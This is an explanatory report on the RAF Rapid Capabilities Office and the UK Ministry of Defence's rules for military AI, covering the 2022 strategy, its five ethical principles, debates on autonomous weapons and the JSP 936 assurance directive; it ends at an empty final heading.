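# The RAF Rapid Capabilities Office under the UK Defence AI Strategy

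## Where does the Rapid Capabilities Office fit in the UK's plans for military AI?

The Rapid Capabilities Office (RCO) is a Royal Air Force (RAF) team that develops selected equipment faster than the United Kingdom's normal defence procurement allows. It works with other defence bodies and with industry, and its projects have included missile decoys, a small satellite and uncrewed aircraft. Projects whose equipment contains artificial intelligence (AI) come under rules that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) began publishing in June 2022. That month, the Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy (the 2022 strategy) set out how the armed forces should adopt AI, and a policy paper, "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible" (the 2022 policy), laid down five ethical principles for its use. In November 2024 the MOD issued Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), a binding directive that turned the principles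 into requirements.

The RCO is older than all of these documents, and the 2022 strategy gives it no specific role. It is one of many defence teams that might develop AI, and it is accountable for that work through the ordinary chain of command.

### Origins and remit

The Chief of the Air Staff, who heads the RAF, ordered the creation of the office in 2016, according to Insight Defence's *Rapid development* (about 2019), which draws on Group Captain Simon Blackwell, then the office's deputy head of operations. Aviation Week's *Rapid Capabilities Office Advancing RAF Ambitions* puts its start in 2017, presumably when it began work. AIN's *UK MOD Makes Permanent Rapid Capabilities Office* reported in July 2018 that the office had become permanent that year.

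The founders of the Rapid Capabilities Office thought defence procurement was too slow and too cautious. Simon Rochelle, the senior RAF officer who presented the office at a London conference in 2018, complained that a culture of seeking perfect solutions and fearing risk led to expensive, drawn-out integration work. "Why aren't we doing acquisition like Google or Elon Musk?" he asked. The rules on military AI conflict somewhat with the push for faster, bolder procurement because they call for evidence before anyone fields a system.

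Blackwell described an office with unusual freedom inside the RAF. It worked directly under a board of senior commanders responsible for operations, equipment procurement, finance, people and training, and the board set its limits. Staff could "fail fast", meaning they could try an ambitious option and drop it if it proved to be of no value, which traditional procurement discourages. They also helped other RAF departments get past obstacles in policy, process and culture.

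The RCO's early projects varied widely. Rochelle publicised two: Carbonite 2, a small satellite that sends back colour video, and BriteCloud, an active decoy that the RAF fielded quickly on its Tornado jets. Insight Defence also lists translation software, a new generation of self-protection flares for aircraft, and a network of sensors that tracks the location and condition of equipment. The much larger Future Combat Air System Technology Initiative, a research programme to prepare for replacing the Typhoon fighter in 2040, also came under the RCO. Its core, Team Tempest, combined government and company money in a portfolio of about £2 billion.

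Most of those projects do not obviously depend on AI, but the RCO's remit has always been broad enough to include it. A minister told Parliament in September 2018 that the office's programmes went beyond equipment to include information analysis and improvements to "people and process" (Parallel Parliament, *RAF Rapid Capability Office*, 2018). The RAF reported that the office has since worked with Airbus and other companies, under the name BABELFISH 7, to demonstrate ways of distributing secure information in near real time. AIN noted in 2018 that some of the RCO's work is classified, so the public list of projects is incomplete.

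The RCO rarely works alone. Its best-known recent product is StormShroud, an uncrewed aircraft that jams enemy radar. The RAF credits its development to the RCO and the Catalyst team in Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the MOD's procurement organisation. The announcement from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's research arm, also credits Dstl and industry partners. Another part of the RAF, 216 Squadron, operates the aircraft with support from the RAF Regiment, according to Defence Industry Europe's *RAF introduces StormShroud*.

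This division of labour affects who is accountable for any AI on board. Any duties related to design and testing fall on the RCO, its partners in DE&S and Dstl, and the manufacturers, while those related to use fall on a squadron and its commanders, who may have had little say in the design.

### The office after Defence Reform

It is hard to establish whether the RCO still exists in the same form. Defence Reform, the MOD's internal reorganisation, has created a Military Strategic Headquarters and a National Armaments Director Group. UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), a new organisation within that group, has a ringfenced budget of £400 million a year (techUK, *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed*, 2025).

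UK Defence Innovation (UKDI) launched on 1 July 2025 by absorbing older bodies. Its *A new era for Defence Innovation* lists the Defence and Security Accelerator, the Defence Innovation Unit, the Future Capability Innovation team from DE&S, and "Command Innovation Hubs". The RCO is not named, but as a team of innovators inside the RAF, it might well count as one of these hubs. A week later, techUK published its own list of the merged bodies and named only one hub, J-Hub. This suggests that the RCO stayed outside UKDI but does not confirm it.

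Better evidence comes from a parliamentary answer in January 2026, six months after UKDI's launch, in which a minister still treated the RCO as an RAF body with active work. The Ministry of Defence's *Rapid £140 million boost for drone and counter-drone tech* had announced more than £140 million of spending through UKDI in December 2025, and a member of Parliament asked which weapon the department would buy for the air-launched collaborative aircraft. The minister declined to give details but said that the RAF's "Rapid Capability Office" was working with industry and allies on technologies for autonomous collaborative platforms (ACPs), the RAF's name for uncrewed aircraft meant to operate with crewed aircraft and with each other (UK Parliament, *Uncrewed Systems*, 2026). His answer would be consistent with an arrangement in which UKDI funds the RCO's development work, though he did not describe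 one.

The RCO was active in January 2026, and nothing that has come to light since then shows it closing, merging or moving. The government's web entry for the *Defence and Security Accelerator*, by contrast, marks that body as closed and merged on 2 February 2026. The lack of a similar notice for the RCO is only weak evidence that it is unchanged, because a team inside the RAF could change its name or reporting line without one, and UK Defence Innovation did not expect to be fully operational until July 2026. The RCO's exact place in the new structure at the end of the year is therefore unclear. Janes (2026) reported that the Defence Investment Plan of 2 July 2026 included £300 million for the aircraft the RCO was working towards, which are uncrewed and will fly alongside fighters.

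### A strategy without a single owner

Wherever the RCO sits, a project of its that contains AI falls under the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022). Ben Wallace, then Defence Secretary, introduced the strategy on 15 June 2022 with the ambition of making British defence the most "effective, efficient, trusted and influential" organisation of its size in its use of AI. It has four objectives:

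- to make defence "AI ready", through skills, data, computing power and changes of policy;
- to adopt AI "at pace and scale" for military advantage;
- to strengthen the British AI industry that serves defence and security;
- to shape the development of AI worldwide in favour of security, stability and democratic values.

The strategy defines AI broadly, as a group of general-purpose technologies that can let machines do tasks that normally require human or animal intelligence, especially when the machines learn those tasks from data. It treats autonomy separately, on a five-step scale that runs from systems operated by a human to systems that make independent decisions within goals defined by humans. An RCO project could therefore involve AI with very little autonomy, such as software that sorts radar signals for an operator.

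The Defence AI Strategy states that "there is no single overall owner for AI in Defence." MOD Head Office sets policy, defines targets and directs some strategic programmes. Strategic Command, which the MOD renamed in 2025, was responsible for making AI work across the branches of the forces. Individual commands and equipment programmes are responsible for most of the delivery, and pursue the forms of AI most relevant to them. The relevant command for the RCO is the RAF.

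There is a reasonable case for not putting one office in charge of all defence AI, because that office would have to understand everything from payroll systems to minehunting boats and fighters. The strategy also leaves the existing authorities for matters such as safety regulation and security accreditation broadly unchanged, while telling them to take account of problems specific to AI. A regulator that could ground an unsafe aircraft before 2022 can still do so. The arrangement is weaker for fast projects that involve several organisations. If the RCO, DE&S, Dstl, a manufacturer and a squadron all work on one aircraft, each can reasonably assume that another has examined the AI, unless a further rule names the person who must. JSP 936 later tried to address this by requiring each major defence organisation to have a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who must ensure that its AI is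 ethically assured.

The strategy also divides delivery into "AI Now" and "AI Next", and the RCO does not fit neatly into either category. AI Now covers mature technology that needs little adaptation, which the Ministry of Defence wanted local teams to find and buy themselves. AI Next covers cutting-edge work with higher technical and policy risks, which the department expected to lead centrally, at least at first, through its science and technology programme. The RCO's rapid adaptation of commercial products seems to fit AI Now, but its work on uncrewed aircraft that cooperate with fighters looks much closer to AI Next if those aircraft depend on advanced AI.

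Neither the RCO nor any of its programmes appears in the strategy's running text. The case studies include an Army planning tool tested on an exercise in 2021, the Royal Navy's autonomous minehunters, and software that finds objects in satellite images, but no RAF project. The only uncrewed combat aircraft named in the text is Russia's S-70 Okhotnik, as an example of the threat. Even so, the department's approach to responsible AI applies "however and wherever" defence uses the technology, and every command had to respond formally to the strategy within six months.

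### Policy from one unit, technical help from another

Two similarly named bodies keep the MOD's AI work consistent. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU), which the MOD created in 2018, makes policy. It acts on behalf of the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the MOD's most senior civil servants, defining and overseeing the frameworks that govern how defence develops and uses AI, including ethical approaches and thresholds of acceptable risk.

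The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) deals with technology. It reached its first operating stage in April 2022, combining expertise from Dstl, DE&S and Defence Digital, the MOD's information technology organisation. It is part of a "Digital Foundry" that Defence Digital leads. The MOD tasked it with championing AI across defence, providing other teams with common services and expertise, and developing and scaling up its own projects.

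The strategy does not give the DAIC the power to approve or stop an RCO project. The closest it comes is calling the centre the MOD's "technical coherence authority", but the duties listed under that phrase are working out which capabilities the UK needs to hold in-house or onshore, helping leaders to understand what AI can do, and spreading lessons between teams. The DAIC has more influence through the Defence AI Technical Strategy, which it was tasked with writing. That document was to bring together the standards and assurance requirements that defence AI projects must apply. (Assurance here means the evidence and checks that justify confidence in a system.) The centre was also to work with Head Office, DE&S and the Defence Safety Authority to help build a framework for testing, certifying and regulating AI.

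The DAIC can shape the standards that an RCO team has to meet and can lend it tools and people, but the strategy leaves the decision to proceed to others. According to Blackwell, the RCO board set the limits of the office's work. Safety and security authorities can object on their own grounds. The DAU can write a policy that rules a project out, though the strategy does not explicitly task it with approving individual projects.

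### The letter of June 2026

The DAU was to lead a refresh of the 2022 strategy after two years, around mid-2024. In June 2026 the MOD's leaders promised an entirely new document.

The Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) is a letter of 10 June to all defence personnel, signed by John Healey, the Defence Secretary, with the Chief of the Defence Staff, the National Armaments Director and two other senior officials. They argued that defence must adopt AI faster than its adversaries or lose its operational advantage. They promised to "bring forward a new Defence Strategic Approach to AI", to which each area of defence would respond with detailed plans. Among the actions they listed were developing the MOD's legal and ethical framework for AI, and exploring with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ways to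 evaluate rapidly "any model, from any supplier for any task". They also wanted a clear route for successful local experiments to spread across defence, which would suit an office like the RCO.

The letter also announced the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, whose mission is close to the RCO's. The taskforce has four areas of work: fusing intelligence, understanding the electromagnetic environment, automating military planning, and using swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems. The second and fourth could easily overlap with the RCO's work on radar jamming and collaborative aircraft. The letter did not mention the RCO, the DAIC or the DAU, or explain how the taskforce and the RCO would divide the work.

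On the public record, the taskforce has more formal freedom than the RCO. It reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff and is exempt from some standard financial and procedural controls, according to the UK Government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. In the same announcement, the government commits the taskforce to "strict policies and assurance processes" and promises an AI Expert Advisory Group with technical, ethical and operational members. This suggests that the exemptions cover spending and paperwork but leave the checks on AI in place, though the government did not list the exempted controls.

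The MOD does not appear to have published the new Defence Strategic Approach by early December 2026. The signatories' letter does not mention the 2022 strategy or say that the new approach would replace it. The 2022 strategy is still the fullest public account of who does what. JSP 936, which the MOD calls its principal policy framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI, sets the binding rules for individual projects.

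## What do the UK's principles for military AI require?

The five principles in the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) apply to every defence system that contains AI, from back-office software to weapons, throughout its life. The MOD developed them with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, and spent more than 18 months consulting over 100 experts. The principles fill less than three pages and add to existing law without replacing it. They contain no numerical standards and leave much to the people who apply them.

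### No bans at the drawing board

The MOD chose not to reject ideas for military AI before anyone had tried to design them, because it thinks limits set at the outset would be arbitrary and soon out of date. It compares this approach to how engineers handle electricity. Engineers planning a large electrical system start with what they want it to achieve, rather than debating whether electricity can ever be safe. They deal with the hazards through design, manufacture, use and disposal, and if necessary change how people operate the system or do more research.

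The comparison with electricity is limited, as the MOD partly concedes. Electricity behaves much the same in a kettle and a radar set, but the MOD lists among its challenges that AI systems can behave unpredictably in new environments or as they learn. Some hazards will therefore appear only once a design is well advanced.

The approach is permissive at the start. The MOD accepts that some concepts "may prove impossible to deliver in a safe and responsible manner", so a team like the RCO could spend a year on an aircraft before finding that nobody can responsibly field it. That suits an office that prides itself on failing fast, provided someone is willing to declare a project a failure. The MOD wants teams to identify legal, safety and ethical risks early, but the 2022 policy sets no fixed point at which an unresolved risk must stop a project.

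### The five principles applied to an aircraft

Suppose a team is building an uncrewed aircraft that searches for mobile missile launchers and reports them to a fighter pilot. Under the first principle, human-centricity, the team must assess whom the aircraft could help or harm. The MOD says that its own personnel, civilians and the targets of military action should all be treated with respect. In this case, they would include the pilot who acts on the reports, the driver of a lorry that the software mistakes for a launcher, and the launcher's crew. The team should prioritise human life and wellbeing "while taking account of military necessity", but the MOD offers no method for weighing one against the other. It also notes that the balance can favour using AI. If the software distinguishes lorries from launchers better than a tired analyst does, leaving it out might be less ethical.

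Responsibility is the strictest of the five principles. The MOD forbids deploying or using AI without clear lines of responsibility and accountability. The team must establish who is responsible for each element of the aircraft and who owns the risks, from development to disposal, even if several suppliers have combined AI with ordinary components. This matters for RCO projects because several organisations usually share them. The last check is the duty holder, who manages activities that could endanger life and should not accept the aircraft unless satisfied that they can exercise control "commensurate with the various risks". The MOD lets duty holders decide what is commensurate.

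The principle of understanding requires different levels of knowledge from different people. A pilot might need to know what the software is for, where not to rely on it and how it tends to fail, while an engineer would need to know much more. The MOD concedes that some machine learning is a "black box" and lets teams audit a system's outputs if they cannot fully explain its workings. For example, a team that cannot say why the software flagged a particular lorry could check thousands of its identifications for accuracy. The audit has to satisfy those who are formally accountable, so the verdict on the same evidence could depend on how demanding the commander is.

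The principle of bias and harm mitigation applies to an aircraft that hunts for launchers because software trained mostly on pictures of desert could easily misread a snowy forest. The team must curate its data carefully, set safeguards and performance thresholds, and apply strict criteria when anyone moves the system to a new setting. The MOD does not specify the thresholds, and it asks for mitigation "wherever possible". The principle addresses unexpected or unintended harm, so the lawful destruction of a launcher would not count as a failure.

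Finally, the aircraft must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", so the team needs evidence that it is. The team must keep testing whether the system performs within acceptable limits, particularly if the software learns or the RAF uses it somewhere new, and must protect it against cyberattack. The limits depend on the job. One false alarm in every twenty reports might be tolerable if a pilot checks each report, but not if the aircraft attacks by itself. Retesting is also difficult to combine with rapid procurement, since frequent software updates are part of the appeal of these aircraft.

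The MOD left these gaps on purpose, arguing that uses of AI in defence vary too much for uniform rules. The principles set out questions a team must be able to answer, and JSP 936 later specified who must answer them and how.

### Weapons and human involvement

The UK does not rule out AI in weapons, but it rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The MOD stated in 2022 that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them.

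The MOD accepts two kinds of human involvement. A person can supervise the weapon in real time, or people can control it by setting its operating limits in advance. Its example is a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. At that speed a missile covers about 1.7 kilometres a second, so a crew that detects one 25 kilometres away has roughly 15 seconds to identify and stop it. The MOD argues that such a ship may need defences that detect the threat and open fire faster than a human could react. Nobody would approve each shot, but people would still be involved, for instance by deciding when to switch the system on, which part of the sky it covers and what kind of object it may shoot at.

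*The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Government, 2024) says human involvement includes every point at which qualified people influence or limit a system's behaviour: testing and training before use, setting parameters and monitoring during use, and investigations and updates afterwards. How much is needed depends on factors such as the purpose, the surroundings and the threat. A battle at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city.

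There is a good argument for this flexibility, since approving every shot can be too slow and approval does not guarantee good judgement. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes a US strike on a school in the Iran war that allegedly relied on outdated data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and human oversight failed to catch the error.

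The standard's weakness is that it sets no minimum level of human involvement. An officer might tell an uncrewed aircraft to attack any launcher it finds within a ten-kilometre square over the next ten minutes, or within a whole province over the next two days. A human has set limits in advance in both cases. Most people would see far more control in the first order, but the 2022 policy does not specify where between the two human involvement stops being appropriate. The MOD decides case by case. Its default is "human-machine teaming", in which people and AI share the work, and it does not assume that more autonomy makes a system more capable.

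### What an Article 36 review tests

A new weapon must also pass a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The relevant law includes international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and which the MOD summarises in four principles: distinction between military targets and civilians, necessity, humanity and proportionality.

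According to the government, British reviewers also assess whether a weapon can function properly for its designed purpose. If the RAF armed the launcher-hunting aircraft, they would want to know whether it could tell a launcher from a lorry in the conditions it was designed for.

A commander can still break the law with a weapon that has passed the review, for example by sending it somewhere so crowded that the expected civilian deaths would be excessive. Rules of engagement and targeting procedures are meant to prevent that. The review also does not test weapons against the five principles, so a legal weapon could still fall short of the MOD's ethical standards.

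A weapon is harder to review when its software changes. The government told the Lords that reviews are iterative and that a new one "would be appropriate" if an update materially changed a weapon. It also admitted that systems that learn after deployment may require changes to the review process. The Lords had asked for thresholds that would trigger a new review, but the government offered nothing more specific than "material changes". A team that updates its software every few weeks would need a more exact threshold.

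### The Lords committee and the government's reply

The most thorough public criticism came from a special committee of the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, which spent much of 2023 examining AI in weapons. The committee supported the MOD's aim of being "ambitious, safe, responsible" but concluded in *Aspiration vs reality* (UK Parliament, 2023) that "aspiration has not lived up to reality". It wanted human control at every stage from design to deployment, and a swift international agreement banning weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

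The committee was surprised that the UK had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, and proposed one. A "fully" autonomous weapon, once switched on, could find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further action by its operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon would have some decision-making autonomy in those critical functions. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Professor Christian Enemark had told the committee that the UK looked like "a bit of an international outlier" on definitions, though he thought context-appropriate human involvement was a promising idea.

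The government refused to adopt any definition. It said campaigners and other states would treat an official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, which it called a threat to British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. It expected adversaries to use such a treaty to constrain the UK while ignoring it themselves. It also argued that humanitarian law already prohibits the outcomes that worried the committee.

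Its other objection was more technical and stronger. The committee's definition depends on what a machine could do once activated, regardless of the controls around it, so a system might count as fully autonomous even if its operators never allow it to act autonomously. For example, the ship's missile defence could fit the definition (if shooting down a missile counts as lethal force) even though its crew had tightly limited what it could fire at.

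That is a reason to write a better definition, but not obviously a reason to have none. The UK has promised not to develop "fully autonomous" weapons, and outsiders cannot easily check that promise while the government declines to define the term. Lord Browne argued similarly when the Lords debated the report in April 2024, saying that even a provisional definition would help and that in making policy "complexity should not be a refuge but a rebuke", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024).

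Lord Houghton, who had sat on the committee, urged the minister not to let "undue caution" hold back progress, arguing that a poorly funded military had to be clever and technically ambitious. Computer Weekly reported that peers were split between those who wanted much more caution and those who wanted less restraint so that the UK could get ahead of its adversaries.

The government conceded more on practical matters. It agreed that operators need proper training, though not an engineer's knowledge, and that AI systems need rigorous testing. It promised to review its testing standards and to publish what became JSP 936. It did not agree to publish annual figures for defence spending on AI, saying this spending was as hard to isolate as the value of the AI in a smartphone.

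The committee also wanted stronger outside scrutiny from the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which the MOD set up in 2021. The panel helped to shape the five principles but had no formal decision-making power. It was not fully independent, because its chair was the Second Permanent Secretary, the official it advised, and five of its fifteen members, including him, were senior MOD officials or officers. When the Lords asked the government to extend the panel's remit to autonomous weapons, the government replied that its terms of reference already covered them, although the MOD had acknowledged in 2022 that the panel had played no part in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons or on AI safety.

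### The UK position after Geneva

States have not yet reached the international agreement that the committee wanted. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that on 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. They did not commit to binding rules. Around 100 countries had wanted that commitment, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

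The outcome is close to what the UK has long said it prefers. The MOD named the convention's expert group as its main forum in 2022, and favoured norms and "positive obligations" showing how states can use autonomy lawfully. The UK did not oppose all prohibitions, and in March 2023 it co-sponsored draft articles that included measures against weapons that by their nature cannot comply with humanitarian law. Later that year it joined other states in instructing the expert group, by consensus, to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

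By September 2026, more than 70 states supported using that work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). It is unclear whether the UK was among them. A month before the Geneva decision, a member of Parliament asked how the UK was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The Foreign Office minister cited a UN resolution, NATO work and a series of international conferences on responsible military AI, but did not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons (UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026)).

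The UK's role in the final bargaining is also unclear, but the UK evidently did not block the result, since the convention works by consensus. The agreement does not change what the RAF may build now. New international rules are unlikely before 2028 and may not be binding.

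## What must a project show before its AI is fielded?

With no new treaty in force, a British team that wants to put AI into military equipment must satisfy existing law, safety regulators and JSP 936. Part 1 of that directive, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), binds MOD staff from a project's first idea to the disposal of the equipment. Neither the directive nor the 2022 policy lists banned systems, so each team has to make its case with evidence.

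### Deciding whether the rules apply

A team first works out whether its system contains AI. The MOD uses much the same broad description of AI as in its 2022 strategy, and its chart of typical techniques ranges from large language models to statistical methods such as linear regression. The scope includes software that recognises objects in surveillance images, learning algorithms in autonomous systems, and tools that divide tasks between crewed and uncrewed forces. It excludes public search engines, predictive text and low-risk office software.

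Systems that mix AI with other software are harder to classify. The launcher-hunting aircraft imagined earlier might use a neural network to spot vehicles and hand-written rules to decide which ones to report. The MOD accepts that such components can be hard to separate and leaves the boundary to the team's judgement. A team in a hurry has an incentive to count less of the system as AI. But it cannot postpone the decision, because the directive applies as soon as anyone sees a possible use for AI.

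### Who has to approve it

At the start, the team must take legal advice and assess the project's ethical risks against the five principles. It must repeat the assessment if a material change alters the overall risk. Each use of AI is rated on the combined likelihood and impact of harm, and the rating determines how senior the approver must be.

| Ethical risk rating | Where the project goes for approval |
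|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible for the project, such as the RAF, which may delegate the decision |

A small project can therefore end up on a minister's desk even if its budget would never take it there.

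The rating reflects residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and works as intended. This test is sensible for a finished system but lenient for one that has not been built. If the team promises that a pilot will check every report of a launcher, it might rate the risk as moderate and keep the decision inside the RAF before anyone knows whether a pilot in combat has time to check. The MOD requires teams to manage risk throughout a system's life, which should eventually expose a weak safeguard, but only after the first approval.

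Projects merit "special attention" if they use AI in kinetic effects (physical force, such as a missile strike) or are novel or contentious. Teams must refer them to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, and notify the Defence AI Centre, "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". It is unclear whether that condition applies to weapons. If it does, a team that rates its weapon's residual risk as moderate might not have to refer it outside its own service.

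The public can see who approves each level of risk, but not how a team should decide whether a risk is severe or major, because the MOD put the assessment framework in Part 2 of the directive. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page on a military ethics website made with Dstl, Part 2 is not currently available to the public. A companion page, *The UK's AI Principles*, mentions that Part 2 includes a five-question primer for teams starting out.

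### Stating where the system works

The team must define the system's operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it is designed to work, and explain them to the people responsible for the risk and to the operators. For the launcher-hunting aircraft, the domain might be open country in daylight, with four known types of launcher. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that AI will make some errors within its domain and does not expect it to be reliable elsewhere.

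Teams must limit what the system can do, for example by place, time or function. For every agreed use, they must state where context-appropriate human involvement occurs and who is accountable. They must also analyse how people and AI divide the work, in every mode and at every level of autonomy, to make sure humans remain accountable for the effects.

A team that buys a civilian robotic or autonomous system containing AI must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the maker had in mind and those of military use, and test how far performance drops. For example, a delivery drone may avoid trees and power lines well but never have operated while an enemy jammed its navigation signals. This requirement is especially relevant to an office that adapts commercial products.

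### Hazards and data

In conventional software, engineers can trace a requirement down to the code that fulfils it. With machine learning they often can't, because no particular line of code recognises a launcher. The team must instead show that the learning algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. It must also analyse the hazards that AI introduces, including failures in the data, and report any new hazards to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole system.

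The UK Ministry of Defence requires three separate sets of data. Developers use training data to build the model and test data to judge when it has learned enough. An independent team then uses verification data to check the result. The separation matters because a model can do well on examples it has effectively memorised and badly on new ones. Developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same test can cause a similar problem.

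The three data sets are not independent if all the pictures come from one week of flights over one training area, because they will have the same gaps however carefully the team divides them. The MOD recommends collecting verification data separately "where possible" but does not require it. It also recommends over-representing rare objects in the data so that the model learns to recognise them, and checking synthetic data carefully because a model may pick up on features that a person would not notice.

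### How many trials are enough?

Testing must cover the whole operational design domain, including its boundaries and realistic unusual cases. The team must also show that the system behaves safely when it meets something outside the domain. It must set clear performance targets and meet them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. The directive gives no figures for the targets or the confidence level, so the following calculation is only an illustration.

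Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time it is used. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the team needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5% or less:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

To support a claim that its AI's failure rate is below 1%, a project needs 299 trials with no failures. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. At ten trials a day, the first set takes about a month and the second about ten months. A single failure would raise the first requirement to 473 trials.

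Those numbers hold only if the trials are independent and represent real use. Three hundred flights past the same decoy on one sunny afternoon would provide very little evidence of how the system performs in snow. If the team wants to make the 1% claim separately for four kinds of weather, it needs 299 clean trials in each, or 1,196 in all. A software update also weakens the evidence, because the team ran the trials on the old version. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to test both old and new behaviour after an update, partly because a model that learns something new can lose an ability it already had.

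Simulation can supply thousands of trials cheaply, but the team must analyse and mitigate any differences between the test environment and the final system. The team can also reduce the work by comparing the AI with whatever it replaces. For example, it may be able to argue that the software poses no greater risk than the human analyst who previously did the job. This standard is reasonable if someone has measured the analyst's error rate.

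### After the system enters service

Teams must monitor whether conditions remain within the operational design domain and whether performance stays acceptable, each at an "appropriate" rate that the directive leaves them to choose. Performance is likely to be the harder of the two to check in war. If the aircraft reports a launcher and the pilot destroys it, nobody may ever get close enough to find out whether it was actually a lorry.

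The rule on withdrawal is firmer. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, including ethical ones, its users must take it out of service until officials at the appropriate level have reviewed it. Teams must also safely halt development or deployment if severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or the risks are catastrophic. The 2022 policy did not include this requirement to halt.

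### Safety and aviation regulation

JSP 936 adds to the MOD's existing safety rules. Teams must comply, where appropriate, with two defence standards, which cover the safety of whole systems and of their software. The software standard addresses machine learning but no other kind of AI, and the MOD's human factors policy does not specifically address AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 12* (2024) adds a common "three lines of defence" model, in which the people doing the work check it before more independent reviewers do.

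Aircraft also come under the Military Aviation Authority, the part of the Defence Safety Authority that regulates British military flying. The public version of JSP 936 does not name it, although the MOD removed references to internal policies before publication. Nothing in the directive exempts aircraft from aviation rules, so a project needs to satisfy both. Evidence that an aircraft is safe to fly does not show that its AI can tell a launcher from a lorry, or vice versa.

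### Evidence from suppliers

The MOD must have as much confidence in AI it buys as in AI it builds. Teams must require suppliers to demonstrate their competence. Suppliers that use open-source or other third-party software must also argue convincingly that it does not undermine confidence in the product. If a supplier's evidence falls short, the MOD team may have to do more assurance work itself.

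A project must document the origin of all the data used to train and test its system, partly to guard against tampering by an adversary. Yet the UK Ministry of Defence only recommends that teams consider access to data and algorithms when they write the contract. A team that buys a finished model without that access may be unable to meet the documentation requirement. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, identifies a similar gap in monitoring. A model that tested well can fail six months into service, but CSIS found that the duty to monitor performance had not yet been turned into concrete contract terms.

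### The Responsible AI Senior Officer

Seventeen defence organisations had nominated a RAISO by October 2025, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). They include the RAF, DE&S, Dstl and the Defence Safety Authority. RAISOs must define roles and fill them with competent people so that their organisation's AI is ethically assured. They must also ensure that someone identifies and manages the risks when a team trades ethical considerations against military effectiveness.

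The MOD describes the RAISO's role as "strategic and facilitative", and a RAISO does not test or certify systems. Project leaders manage most risks locally and escalate the serious ones. They must tell the RAISO about AI projects of "medium or high risk", although neither term appears in the five-level scale used to decide who approves a project. The MOD recommends but does not require an ethics manager and an independent ethics check for large or ethically risky projects.

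Every year, each organisation's executive board must send the Second Permanent Secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance, with evidence that an auditor could examine. These statements cover whole organisations, so even a sound statement does not show that any particular aircraft is ready.

When AI passes from developers to operators, the current RAISO must ensure that the receiving organisation has proper lines of accountability, and the new RAISO must understand and accept the risk. This works well for a transfer from Dstl or DE&S to the RAF, since a second senior person has a reason to ask difficult questions. But if the Rapid Capabilities Office transfers AI to an RAF squadron, the same RAISO would presumably fill both roles, because both organisations belong to the RAF.

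### How firm is "must"?

In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" marks good practice that teams are to follow as far as they can. For example, a team "must" keep its three sets of data separate, but it "should" produce figures showing how much of the operational design domain its tests covered.

The UK Ministry of Defence recognises that some AI may be unable to comply with all of the compulsory requirements, and lets teams tailor the directive if they assess and manage the additional risk. The stated ground for tailoring is that compliance is not possible, so a tight deadline would not obviously qualify.

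The cover note is more relaxed than the directive, which it describes as "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Organisations that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The MOD also did not want the rules to hinder essential research. This allowance was realistic in 2024, since teams could not follow guidance that did not yet exist. But it means that a team can record an unmet "must" in a risk register, and the MOD set no date for the allowance to end. Some limits look harder to put off, such as the rule that teams must not adopt AI at all if the difficulty of assuring it leaves too much risk.

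The MOD promised to review the directive at least every two years. It had issued a version to staff by 24 May 2024 (UK Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024*, 2024) and published version 1.1 that November, so a review was due by November 2026 at the latest. As of early December 2026, no newer version appears to be public. The MOD may have reviewed the text without changing it, or it may be waiting for the new strategic approach that its leaders promised in June.

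### Progress since 2024

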